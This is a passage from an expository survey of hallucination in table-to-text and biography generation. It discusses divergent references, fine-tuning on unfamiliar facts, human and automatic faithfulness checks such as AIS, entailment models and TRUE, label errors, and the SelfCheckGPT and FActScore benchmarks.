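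To get the most reliable headlines, the researchers also generated many candidates and picked one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. Crowdworkers gave these headlines an average factuality rating of 3.79, compared with 3.63 for the human headlines and 3.51 for a standard model using beam search, which looks for a sentence with high overall probability. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of truncation because the standard model didn't use the same selection step. Without that step, truncation still improved a general measure of quality from 0.58 to 0.70.

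ROUGE scores barely reflected the change, at 23.2 for loss truncation and 22.8 for two alternatives. Kang and Hashimoto did not expect such a measure to capture the full benefit, because it also rewards imitating invalid references. On E2E, however, BLEU rose from 0.64 to 0.72. Kang and Hashimoto did not test WikiBio, where Tian and colleagues considered discarding whole examples impractical because so many of the references are divergent.

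### Whether models amplify the problem

A model that perfectly imitated its training data would produce unsupported content about as often as the references do. Dziri and colleagues used this idea to separate the dataset's contribution from the model's. The two linguists who had checked the human replies in three conversation datasets also checked 200 replies from each of three models. The percentages of replies with unsupported content, including opinions, were as follows:

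| Replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

GPT-2, a general language model from 2019, amplified the problem by 15 to 19 percentage points. DoHA, which processes the passage and the conversation separately, showed a clear increase only on Topical-Chat. Its other increases, and CTRL's slight ones, could be due to chance, which can produce differences of roughly ten points in samples of this size.

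CTRL is a version of GPT-2 that uses tags, much like Filippova's, to steer it toward objective, supported replies. On Wizard of Wikipedia it produced far less unsupported content than people did, but 42% of its replies were "uncooperative", compared with 8.5% of the human ones. Most of CTRL's uncooperative replies copied large parts of the passage without responding to what the other speaker said.

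Dziri and colleagues suggested several causes of amplification but did not test them. During training, a model continues from human-written words, but when generating text it continues from its own, so one mistake can lead to others. Random sampling of words may also add errors. Kang and Hashimoto's results support this second explanation, since the same standard model was rated 2.96 for factuality with random sampling and 3.51 with beam search.

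Models trained on WikiBio do not seem to amplify unsupported content. Rebuffel and colleagues' program flagged 23.82% of the words in the references as unsupported, but only 4.20% of those in the standard model's output. A likely reason is that a specific detail, such as a month, has a low probability, so a system that searches for the most probable sentence often leaves it out. But when such a model does add a detail, the detail is usually a guess, whereas the Wikipedia editor probably knew the fact.

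### Fine-tuning language models on facts they do not know

Current language models learn many facts before fine-tuning, the further training on example answers that teaches them to follow instructions. When such a model writes a biography from memory, those facts take the place of the infobox. An example answer that contains facts the model has not learned is then similar to a divergent reference.

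*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested this by varying the share of unfamiliar facts in a set of questions and answers used for fine-tuning. The model learned these facts more slowly than familiar ones, and its tendency to give wrong answers increased linearly as it learned them. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes related research in which models responded to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers given to unfamiliar questions in their training data. Much the same happens on WikiBio, where models learn the form of an answer without the knowledge behind it.

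Training on unfamiliar facts may be an additional cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. They tested it on other facts it had known before this training. Accuracy peaked at 93% and then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. It stayed at about 96% when the training data contained only familiar facts.

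To find out why, Kaplan and colleagues taught models which country each invented place was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes for names. With a million new facts, accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the invented names were realistic, but by no more than four when they were codes. If training had taught the model to answer without knowing, both kinds of name should have lowered accuracy by similar amounts. The researchers concluded that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names.

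Penalizing changes in the model's predictions relative to an earlier copy of itself cut the loss of accuracy from about 15 points to two, and the model still learned nearly all of the new facts. The experiment measured forgetting but did not test whether a model invents details about people it never learned about.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, came closer to the WikiBio situation because they tested biographies. They split the example answers into claims and checked whether the original model could recall each one. For every claim, they asked five questions and collected two answers to each. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradictory one. They then trained the same model on three versions of the data and asked it for biographies of 500 people, which they checked against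 Wikipedia:

| Known claims in the training data | Supported claims in the biographies | Number of supported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |

Replacing half of the unknown claims with known ones made almost no difference to factual precision (the percentage of claims that are supported), while removing all of them raised it by about 12 points. But the model then refused to write about 43% of the people, and the precision figures exclude refusals. If these were mostly people it knew little about, part of the improvement comes from avoiding difficult cases. All three versions had the same number of refusals in their training data, so the increase in refusals did not come from more examples of refusing. The answers did differ in length, from an average of 12.6 claims in the version with no known claims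 to 16.5 in the version with only known ones.

The older finding therefore partly holds for language models. Training on claims a model has no grounds for still encourages unsupported output, but it can also make the model lose facts it had already learned. Both 2026 studies used models with at most eight billion parameters, and neither gave the model a table to describe. Fine-tuning is also an unreliable way to supply missing facts. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a fine-tuned model reached up to 80% accuracy on questions similar to its training data, but recalled none of the tested information about new entities with uncommon names.

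*An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024) sorted test items for describing tables and other data by how far their references diverged from the source. Every language model was less factually consistent on the more divergent items, although the decline was smaller for larger models. Models do not see the test references when writing, so the references cannot directly cause these errors. One possible explanation is that references diverge most when the source lacks information that such descriptions usually contain, which leaves the model with more gaps to fill.

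## Checking support directly, with human raters and entailment models

Raters can evaluate an output more directly by asking whether the source supports each statement in it. If they see the source but not the reference, unsupported statements in the reference cannot affect their answers. The faithfulness ratings of WikiBio systems came from roughly this kind of check, but studies that gave raters different instructions reported very different rates for the same network.

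### A standard procedure for raters

Rashkin and colleagues tried to make such checks more uniform. Their procedure, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), applies the "According to P, s" test in a fixed order. For a sentence that describes a table, it works as follows:

1. The rater sees the sentence without the table and decides whether all of it is understandable. If it isn't, the rating ends there.
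2. The interface shows the table, along with its titles and any accompanying text. Highlighted cells suggest where to look.
3. The rater decides whether this material supports everything in the sentence. One unsupported detail is enough for a "no".
4. Five raters judge each sentence, and the majority decides.

Raters can also flag an item they cannot judge, for example because the text is garbled or the table requires expert knowledge. The AIS score is the percentage of understandable sentences that the source fully supports.

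Hiding the table at first stops raters from using it to fill in what the sentence leaves out. "Mikhnevich and Avdeyeva finished with 19.66 metres" fails the first step because it doesn't say what they finished. A version that mentions the women's shot put at the 2009 World Championships passes.

In the third step, raters may draw simple inferences. A table of population figures supports the statement that Albanians are the largest ethnic group in the municipality of Gjilan, even if this isn't written in any cell. But a sentence about the "seats" a Costa Rican candidate won in each town in 1825 isn't supported, because the table doesn't show what its numbers count. Some mistakes are harder to spot. One model wrote that a candidate named Churchill had won the 1877 New York state election against Tremain, Bostwick and others. The candidates were running for different offices on the same party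 ticket, and Churchill seems to have lost.

In the table-to-text instructions, Rashkin and colleagues tell raters to ignore whether the table is correct or trustworthy, treating that as a separate question. If the infobox for Frederick Parker-Rhodes has the wrong dates, a sentence that copies them still counts as supported.

### How well raters agree

Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time raters for the task. In the pilot phase, the raters had to justify every decision in writing. For table-to-text generation, they judged 200 ToTTo references and 200 outputs from each of five models.

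Two raters agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence was supported. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.74. These figures imply an expected chance agreement of about 69%, which is high because most of the sentences were supported.

This is much better than the kappa of 0.30 that Dhingra and colleagues obtained for WikiBio references. Training probably explains part of the difference, but the data may also have been easier. ToTTo's annotators had already removed unsupported phrases from its references, while WikiBio has many borderline cases.

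Raters can also agree with one another and still be too lenient. Two of the researchers judged 50 news summaries and 50 answers to questions. The raters' agreement with the researchers on whether the source supported the text, measured by alpha, was 0.61 for summaries and 0.54 for answers, lower than the 0.69 and 0.76 among the raters. The researchers were generally stricter, especially when a text or its source was vague. They did not make this comparison for tables.

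The raters also applied AIS to the references of four datasets. The percentages below are AIS scores:

| Dataset | References | Highest-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| ToTTo (tables) | 91.0 | 88.6 |
| QReCC (question answering) | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | 54.1 | 99.4 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia (conversation) | 15.6 | 92.4 |

The best system on CNN/Daily Mail copies sentences from the article, and the best one on Wizard of Wikipedia was specially trained to stay close to its passage. A system that perfectly imitated the human references would have a far lower AIS score on either dataset. The 15.6% is well below the 38% of replies that Dziri and colleagues' linguists found fully supported. Rashkin and colleagues included only replies to messages with a question mark, and a question such as "have you ever been there?" prompts a personal answer that no encyclopedia can support.

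A high AIS score doesn't make a text useful. When a user asked when the British Invasion in music happened, one model listed the bands involved without giving a date. The reply passed because the source supported it.

### Two sets of evidence for the same biographies

Even with a careful procedure, the result depends on which text the raters consult. Fan and Gardent (2022), in *Generating Full Length Wikipedia Biographies*, had people check the same generated text against two kinds of evidence. Their system searches the web for a person's name and occupation, selects about 1,000 words of relevant material, and writes a biography section by section, citing the pages it used. They removed Wikipedia from the search results so the system could not copy the article it was supposed to write.

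For each sentence in 100 generated sections, a rater decided whether the information was in the matching section of the real Wikipedia article and whether it was in the cited web document. The Wikipedia section lacked 68% of the generated information. The web document contained 17% of that missing information, or about 12% of everything the system wrote (0.68 × 0.17). Counting either text as evidence therefore lowers the unsupported share from 68% to about 56%. A researcher who used only Wikipedia would have counted that 12% as hallucinated.

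The remaining 56% can't be read as an error rate, partly because raters treated a partial match as no match. If the system wrote that someone was born in Chicago in 1968 and Wikipedia mentioned only Chicago, the whole statement counted as missing. Some of the rest may have been true but absent from both texts, and much of it could have been false. One generated biography of the Canadian film director Ashley McKenzie gives her birthplace as Montreal in one section and London in the next, and states that her father was in the Beatles. Only one person rated each section, so there is no measure of agreement between raters.

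### What published evaluations leave out

Readers often cannot tell how raters reached their verdicts. In *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025) examined 64 human evaluations of hallucination from papers published between 2019 and 2024. Of these, 31 covered summarization and nine covered data-to-text generation.

All but five evaluations included a definition of hallucination, but some definitions were hard to apply. One set of instructions reserved a score of 0 for outputs with "no stuff that is not factual". The definitions were also generally vague about whether a hallucination had to contradict the evidence or only lack support.

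Most evaluations compared outputs with the source. Seven used external knowledge, and in 11 cases Schmidtová and colleagues couldn't tell what evidence was used. Only six gave raters examples of what to look for.

No agreement figure was available for 27 of the 64. Schmidtová and colleagues classed agreement as high in 20 of the other 37, medium in 15 and low in two. They suspect that some researchers left out poor results, in which case typical agreement is worse than in these 37. The sample was also not random, since it came from the 150 papers that mentioned hallucination and human evaluation most prominently, and papers that say less about these subjects may well report less about their methods.

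Human evaluation is also becoming less common relative to automatic methods. Schmidtová and colleagues found that, among papers that mention hallucination, one used a language model as the judge in 2023 and 40 did in 2024.

### Checking tables with an entailment model

An early automatic check used an entailment model, which takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, applied an existing entailment model to tables without training it further. They first used a template to turn each table entry into a simple sentence, because the model had been trained on ordinary text.

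In their example, the data contain two facts about a restaurant called Blue Spice, that it is a pub and that it is by the river. The output is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The method checks whether the output entails each fact, and then whether the facts together entail the output:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailed | Neutral | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
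| The output | Blue Spice is a pub | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| The output | Blue Spice is by the river | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Both facts | The output | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.72 |

A check passes only if entailment is the most probable of the three. Here the first check correctly detects that the output omits the pub, and the third correctly detects that it adds the remark about children.

The model is wrong to label these as contradictions, though, because a pub can admit children. The right label in both cases was "neutral". The error made no difference to Dušek and Kasner, who needed to know only whether a statement was entailed, but it would matter to someone who wanted the model to separate false additions from unsupported ones.

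On E2E, the method agreed with a script written for that dataset on 93.3% of outputs. On WebNLG, it agreed with human ratings more than 75% of the time. Dušek and Kasner reviewed 100 disagreements from each dataset and concluded that their method was right in 45 of the E2E cases and 42 of the WebNLG cases. WebNLG's raters had often marked down accurate sentences for bad grammar. The separate first step of AIS should reduce this confusion.

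Judged against expert labels for E2E, the method was 97.8% accurate on system outputs but 70.0% accurate on human-written texts by crowdworkers, whose wording varied more. It sometimes rejected reasonable paraphrases, such as "cheap" for a price of less than £20. It would therefore probably be less reliable for finding unsupported statements in WikiBio's references than in generated biographies.

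Dušek and Kasner did not test on WikiBio, and the first two checks would not suit it because a good one-sentence biography leaves out most of the infobox. For tasks where the system has to select facts, they recommend checking only for additions.

### Comparing automatic checks

Honovich and colleagues (2022), in *TRUE*, compared 12 automatic measures on 11 existing human-labeled datasets. The datasets cover summarization, conversation, fact-checking and paraphrasing, but not tables. Each item consists of a source text, a second text and a yes-or-no label for whether the source supports all the factual information in the second text, regardless of whether that information is true. Some of the datasets originally had separate labels for claims the evidence refutes and claims it does not settle. *TRUE* combines them, so unsupported additions get the same label whether they are true or false.

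The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, expressed as percentages. Each is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen supported text above a randomly chosen unsupported one. Random guessing scores 50. The average leaves out two datasets because one of the measures was trained on some of their data.

| Measure | Average of nine datasets | XSum summaries labeled by Maynez and colleagues |
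|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the source | 63.8 | 46.2 |
| BERTScore | 71.4 | 62.8 |
| Questions and answers | 80.7 | 68.7 |
| Entailment model | 81.5 | 77.9 |
| Average of three measures | 86.0 | 76.6 |

The question-based measure generates questions from the output, answers them from the source and compares the answers. The last row shows this measure combined with two entailment measures.

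Counting shared words can be an unreliable way to check support even when divergent references aren't involved. Here every measure used the source, and word overlap still did worse than guessing on the XSum summaries.

An entailment model also fails to measure support properly when the reference text is incomplete. In addition to collecting human ratings, Fan and Gardent used an entailment model to compare generated biographies with Wikipedia. Only 17.9% of their best system's sentences had an equivalent in the reference article. The model could recognize paraphrases, but it could not verify information that Wikipedia left out.

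Even the three best measures in *TRUE* missed small errors. All three accepted an output that called "philately" a French word, although the source said it was the English version of one. They were also less accurate on sources longer than 200 tokens, but this would rarely matter for WikiBio, whose infoboxes are much shorter.

### Language models that mark errors

An entailment model usually gives one verdict for the whole text, without showing which words are unsupported. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (2024), Kasner and Dušek had people and GPT-4 mark the errors in texts that openly available language models had written from data. In a poster, they summarize the procedure in three steps, none of which requires a reference text: collect data in a common format, have a model describe it, and mark every stretch of text that contains an error.

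Both the human annotators and GPT-4 found at least one semantic error in more than 80% of the outputs from the open models of early 2024. This is the share of texts that contained an error, not the share of statements that were wrong.

Later studies examined how far such annotations can replace human ones. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, compared language models with skilled human annotators on descriptions of data, translations and propaganda. The models agreed only moderately with the people about what to mark, but they made mistakes about as often as skilled crowdworkers and cost far less. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026) continues this research without new human annotations.

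Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025) gave people and language models the same instructions for judging systems in a shared task on describing data in English and Spanish. The two groups usually ranked the systems similarly, but the models gave higher scores. A language model may therefore rank systems well but still overstate how good they are.

### Errors in the test labels

Researchers judge these automatic checks by comparing them with human labels, which can also be wrong. When Honovich and colleagues reviewed 100 random items from *TRUE*, they found ten labeling errors. Of 80 items that all three of their best measures had apparently gotten wrong, 35 were mislabeled.

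Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, studied the problem more systematically. They took 160 items from each of four *TRUE* datasets and had GPT-4, PaLM 2, Mistral and Llama 3 label them, using four differently worded prompts for each model. They averaged the answers into a single prediction. When this prediction differed from the original label, two of the researchers reviewed the item without seeing either one and discussed any disagreements.

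| Dataset | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| XSum summaries (Maynez and colleagues) | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN (conversation) | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS (paraphrasing) | 22.5% | 6.2% |

In one BEGIN item, the source describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the reply is "She is the nominee in 2016." The reviewers reversed the original label of "inconsistent". Some of BEGIN's errors may come from how *TRUE* simplified its labels. BEGIN has a separate category for generic replies, but *TRUE* counts them all as inconsistent, even though a generic reply may contain nothing that needs support.

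Correcting the labels changed the measured performance of the models considerably. These are again areas under the ROC curve, as percentages:

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 81 | 91 |
| Llama 3 | 75 | 86 |
| DeBERTa, trained on entailment and then on these datasets | 93 | 91 |
| DeBERTa, trained only on these datasets | 84 | 80 |

GPT-4 rose from third place to first among nine models, while the second version of DeBERTa fell from second to eighth. Both versions of DeBERTa were trained on other items from the same four datasets. They may have learned the original annotators' habits, including their mistakes, which would have helped only as long as the test labels contained the same mistakes.

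The size of the improvement is less certain, because the reviewers looked only at labels that the language models disputed. Every correction therefore moved a label toward the models' combined prediction, and any mistake the models shared with the original annotators stayed in the data. The percentages imply 84 corrections among the 640 items, which automatically raised the accuracy of the combined prediction from about 72% to 85%. GPT-4 also had an advantage, because it contributed to that prediction. GPT-4o did not contribute, but it probably makes many of the same judgments.

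The finding that many labels are wrong is more reliable, since the reviewers did not know which verdict came from the models. It is also consistent with the ten errors found in 100 random items. Because of such errors, an estimate of how well an automatic check works could easily be off by several percentage points. None of the four datasets contains tables, so the error rate for table-to-text labels could differ.

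### True statements that the source lacks

Checking against the infobox would correct BLEU's ranking of the three descriptions of Michael Dahlquist. The output that mentions his birthplace, Seattle, would pass even though the reference omits it, and the one that says he was in the Grateful Dead would fail. But an output that correctly says he was in Silkworm would also fail, because the infobox doesn't support that statement.

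Rashkin and colleagues give a similar example from question answering. A reference answer states that the song "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The source, a passage about Liverpool's football club, names the musical but not the year. Raters marked the answer as unsupported, although 1945 is correct.

This is the right result if the task is only to describe the source. Dhingra and colleagues had the same goal when they told workers to penalize true statements that went beyond the WikiBio tables. But for someone who wants to know whether a biography is accurate, it is a false positive. Better raters or a better entailment model cannot prevent it, because the source lacks the information needed to confirm the claim. The evaluator has to look elsewhere, as Fan and Gardent's raters did when they consulted the web document. When a language model writes a biography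 from memory, there is no source table, so the evaluator has to choose all of the evidence.

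## How biography benchmarks for language models use Wikipedia as the answer key

The biography benchmarks introduced for language models in 2023 usually give the model only a person's name. The model writes a biography from what it learned in training, and an evaluator checks it, typically against Wikipedia.

Using Wikipedia as the answer key removes one of WikiBio's problems but makes the other worse. The evaluator no longer measures how closely a text resembles one editor's sentence, so a model gains no advantage by copying the habits of divergent references. However, the evaluator can now wrongly flag any true claim that Wikipedia omits as an error.

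### GPT-3's biographies of people in WikiBio

For *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) needed biographies with labeled errors to test a new way of detecting hallucinations. To avoid very obscure people, they kept only the 20% of WikiBio's test items with the longest opening paragraphs, then drew 238 at random. For each one, they prompted GPT-3 (text-davinci-003, from November 2022) with "This is a Wikipedia passage about" and the person's name.

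Annotators labeled all 1,908 sentences in the resulting passages:

| Label | Definition | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inaccurate | Entirely hallucinated and unrelated to the topic | 761 | 39.9% |
| Minor inaccurate | Related to the topic, with some non-factual information | 631 | 33.1% |
| Accurate | The information is accurate | 516 | 27.0% |

In 32 of the passages, every sentence was major inaccurate, which means that GPT-3 had made up the person's whole life.

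The main test combines the first two labels into one non-factual class, so a sentence with four true claims and one wrong date counts the same as a sentence that is entirely false. Manakul and colleagues acknowledged that a sentence can mix factual and non-factual information, and suggested splitting sentences into smaller claims.

Two annotators labeled 201 of the sentences, and the worse label was kept when they disagreed. Their kappa was 0.595 for the three labels and 0.748 for factual versus non-factual. If both used the labels in about the same proportions as in the whole set, the second figure corresponds to disagreement on roughly 10% of these sentences, or about 20. Keeping the worse label therefore had little effect on the overall 73%. Only one annotator labeled the other 1,707 sentences, so any mistakes in those labels went uncorrected.

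The detector, SelfCheckGPT, checks each sentence against 20 more passages that GPT-3 writes about the same person, not against Wikipedia. GPT-3 writes these passages with some randomness in the choice of words. Facts the model has learned should appear in most of them, while invented details should vary. In the most accurate version, ChatGPT labels each extra passage as supporting the sentence or not, and the sentence's hallucination score is the share of passages labeled as not supporting it.

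### Why guessing scores 73%

Researchers usually report results on this set as the area under the precision-recall curve. A detector scores every sentence and flags those above a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are non-factual, and recall is the share of non-factual sentences that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold increases recall and usually reduces precision. The area under the resulting curve is 1 for a perfect detector.

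A detector that assigns scores at random does surprisingly well. If it flags 500 sentences, about 365 will be non-factual, because 73% of all the sentences are. Precision stays at about 0.73 whatever the recall, so the area under the precision-recall curve is also about 0.73. Manakul and colleagues list this baseline as 72.96 on a scale of 0 to 100.

A score of 80 on this set is therefore much less impressive than it looks. A better guide is how much of the distance between guessing and perfection a detector covers:

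(score − 72.96) / (100 − 72.96)

A score of 80 covers about 26% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score. The best version of SelfCheckGPT scored 93.42, which covers 76%. When the task is to find the accurate sentences instead, guessing scores 27.04 and the same version scores 67.09, which covers 55%.

The baseline also depends on how often the model makes mistakes. If only 10% of a newer model's sentences were non-factual, guessing would score 10, so the results for GPT-3's passages don't apply to more accurate text.

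### What the annotators' labels mean

The three labels are defined by whether information is factual, not by whether Wikipedia supports it. The definitions don't refer to any evidence text, and no label covers a detail that an annotator can neither confirm nor refute. An annotator who found no trace of such a detail still had to label the sentence accurate or inaccurate.

Later papers describe the standard differently. The survey *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) says the dataset is meant to judge factuality "with respect to the original article". *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) cites the same work as an example of treating factual precision as a "single global truth". A true detail that the article omits could count as an error under the first description but should not under the second.

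An experiment by Manakul and colleagues gives some indirect evidence. They replaced the 20 extra GPT-3 passages with the person's opening paragraph from WikiBio and had ChatGPT check each sentence against it. The correlation between ChatGPT's scores and the annotators' scores for whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86, so the paragraph predicted the labels better than the extra passages did. But the score for finding accurate sentences rose only from 67.09 to 73.11. It would have been 100 if the annotators had accepted only what the paragraph supports and ChatGPT had made no mistakes. The gap could come from sentences that the annotators confirmed elsewhere or from ChatGPT's errors, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

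The same replacement lowered a simpler detector's correlation with the annotators' passage scores from 0.65 to 0.29. This detector looks for words that seldom occur in the comparison text, and Manakul and colleagues explained that a single paragraph is too little text to estimate how common words are. In effect, the detector treated words as suspicious because a short reference lacked them.

### A 2022 model's errors in 2025 and 2026

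Researchers still use these passages, partly because there are few other datasets for testing methods that compare several answers. In *FactSelfCheck*, Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) knew of no other dataset designed for such methods, so they created one. They also pointed out that the GPT-3 set has no separate data for tuning a detector. The developers of a rival method had tuned six settings on the same passages they used to test it, which can make a method look better than it is.

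Sawczyn and colleagues wanted to evaluate individual facts, such as that Robert Smith is a member of The Cure. They extracted 5,488 facts from the GPT-3 passages and had GPT-4o decide whether each person's Wikipedia biography supported them. The passages now have both human labels for whether a sentence is factual and GPT-4o labels for whether Wikipedia supports a fact. A detector could do better on one set of labels than the other just because the standards differ.

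In *SelfCheckAgent*, Muhammed, Rabby and Auer (2025) tested many combinations of models and prompts. In *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, Wilson and Akrout (2026) tried to avoid generating extra passages. Their method represents each token as a list of numbers and learns how these numbers change from one token to the next, separately for factual and hallucinated text. It then checks which of the two patterns better predicts a new text.

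| Detector | Score for non-factual sentences | Share of the distance from guessing to perfection |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 72.96 | 0% |
| SelfCheckGPT, comparing meanings with BERTScore (2023) | 81.96 | 33% |
| SelfCheckGPT, asking ChatGPT (2023) | 93.42 | 76% |
| RoBERTa-large (Muhammed and colleagues) | 76.44 | 13% |
| Llama 3.1, reasoning step by step, without extra training (Muhammed and colleagues) | 63.88 | −34% |
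| GPT-4o, comparing extra passages (Muhammed and colleagues) | 94.14 | 78% |
| Best version by Wilson and Akrout | 85.3 | 46% |

A score of 76.44 is only slightly better than guessing, and 63.88 is worse, but without the baseline both could easily look better than they are. The best scores in the table barely improved between 2023 and 2025. Mistaken labels may be part of the reason, since even a perfect detector would lose points wherever an annotator was wrong.

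Wilson and Akrout report that their method outperforms SelfCheckGPT at finding non-factual sentences. But the SelfCheckGPT score they list, 81.96, is for the version that uses BERTScore. The version that asks ChatGPT scored about eight points higher than their best result. They also fit their method on 206 of the passages and tested it on only 32, while their baseline of 73.0 is the score for guessing on all 238. Guessing could score a few points higher or lower on those 32.

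### FActScore: one claim at a time

Min and colleagues published a different kind of benchmark in the same year. FActScore measures how accurate a model's biographies are, rather than how well a detector finds the errors in them. It divides a text into what they call atomic facts, short sentences with one piece of information each, and calculates the factual precision of every biography. The model's score is the average over the N people it agreed to write about:

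FActScore = (1/N) × Σ (supported claims / all claims)

A short biography therefore counts as much as a long one, and a refusal doesn't lower the score.

For the original study, the researchers chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread evenly over levels of fame and regions of the world. They gave three systems the prompt "Tell me a bio of" followed by each person's name. InstructGPT (text-davinci-003, which also wrote the passages for Manakul and colleagues) split the texts into claims, and human annotators corrected the splits. Freelance fact-checkers then used English Wikipedia to label each claim Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant.

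"Not-supported" covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims for which it has no evidence. "Irrelevant" covers claims unrelated to the person and claims that depend on an unsupported one. For example, one system wrote that the singer Ylona Garcia had appeared in the program *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. The fact-checkers found no support for the appearance, so they labeled the separate claim that *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a TV show irrelevant.

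Irrelevant claims count in the denominator, so they lower the score even when they are true. The published label counts make it possible to calculate how much difference this makes:

| System | Supported | Not-supported | Irrelevant | No biography | FActScore | Score without irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.3% | 43.2% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.5% |
| ChatGPT | 50.0% | 27.5% | 8.3% | 14.2% | 58.3% | 64.5% |
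| PerplexityAI | 64.9% | 11.1% | 14.8% | 9.3% | 71.5% | 85.4% |

PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering, lost more points to irrelevant claims than to unsupported ones. It often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Its score of 71.5% therefore understates the share of its claims about the right person that Wikipedia supported.

The same InstructGPT model had 27% of its sentences labeled accurate in the earlier set and 42.5% of its claims supported here. The people and the standards were different, but scoring claims instead of sentences also affects the result. InstructGPT's sentences contained about four claims each, and one wrong claim makes the whole sentence inaccurate.

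### Support from a named source instead of truth

Min and colleagues argued that the truth of a statement should depend on a source that users trust, so they asked whether Wikipedia supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true regardless of source. This assumes that whether the source supports a claim is not open to debate, that every claim matters equally, and that the source contains no contradictions. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these meet the assumptions reasonably well.

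In the 10% of the data that two people labeled, the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, so they are higher than kappas would be.

Even with a named source, some cases were hard to decide. Min and colleagues attributed about 70% of the disagreements to debatable claims. One text said that the cricketer Jack Leach had "since become" a member of England's Test team. He was a member, but the timing was less clear. Another called Chadwick Boseman, an actor who had produced one music video, a producer. A further 21% of the disagreements were mistakes by the fact-checkers.

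### Two audits of unsupported claims

To see what lay behind the label "Not-supported", Min and colleagues examined 30 such claims by PerplexityAI:

| Reason for the label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A Wikipedia sentence contradicts the claim | 13 | 43.3% |
| The page doesn't mention something it should if the claim were true | 7 | 23.3% |
| The claim is subjective | 5 | 16.7% |
| The fact-checker made a mistake | 3 | 10.0% |
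| The claim is irrelevant | 1 | 3.3% |
| Wikipedia is inconsistent and wrong | 1 | 3.3% |

They called the second group "page-level contradictions", but the evidence in these cases was only that the claim was missing from Wikipedia. How convincing this is depends on the claim. PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the notable films of the actress Julia Faye, and neither her page nor the film's mentions the other. A notable role would probably appear on at least one of them. PerplexityAI also wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to various charities. His page doesn't mention any donations, but an encyclopedia could easily leave them out.

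The three mistakes involved information that was on Wikipedia, but typically not on the person's own page. Zamfir Arbore's work for the newspaper *Românul*, for instance, is mentioned on the newspaper's page but not on his. The result can therefore depend on how many pages a fact-checker opens, even when the official source is all of Wikipedia.

In the second audit, which dealt with omissions, Min and colleagues searched the entire web for evidence supporting 30 unsupported claims by ChatGPT about people in their two rarest categories. They found support for three, including the claim that Hibo Wardere had published a memoir about female genital mutilation, which Google Books confirmed but Wikipedia did not mention.

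If 10% of ChatGPT's unsupported claims were false positives, correcting them would raise its score from 58.3% to about 61.5%. This wouldn't change the conclusion that the 2023 model made many errors. The 10% rate also suggests that gaps in Wikipedia explain little of the decline in ChatGPT's score from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. But the estimate is based on only 30 claims, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 26%. It also covers only one model. If another model made fewer false claims, true claims could be a much larger share of those that Wikipedia doesn't support.

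### The automatic version

Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia, adds the claim and asks a language model "True or False?" Some versions combine the answer with a second test, based on how predictable the words of the claim are. The model could also draw on what it learned in training, so its answer may not be based only on the passages.

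The reported error was less than two percentage points, but no single version achieved this for all three systems. One based on Llama was off by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. One based on ChatGPT was off by 0.8 for PerplexityAI, but by 5.1 and 6.8 for the other two. Both ranked the systems correctly. The total error can also be small because wrong decisions about individual claims cancel out.

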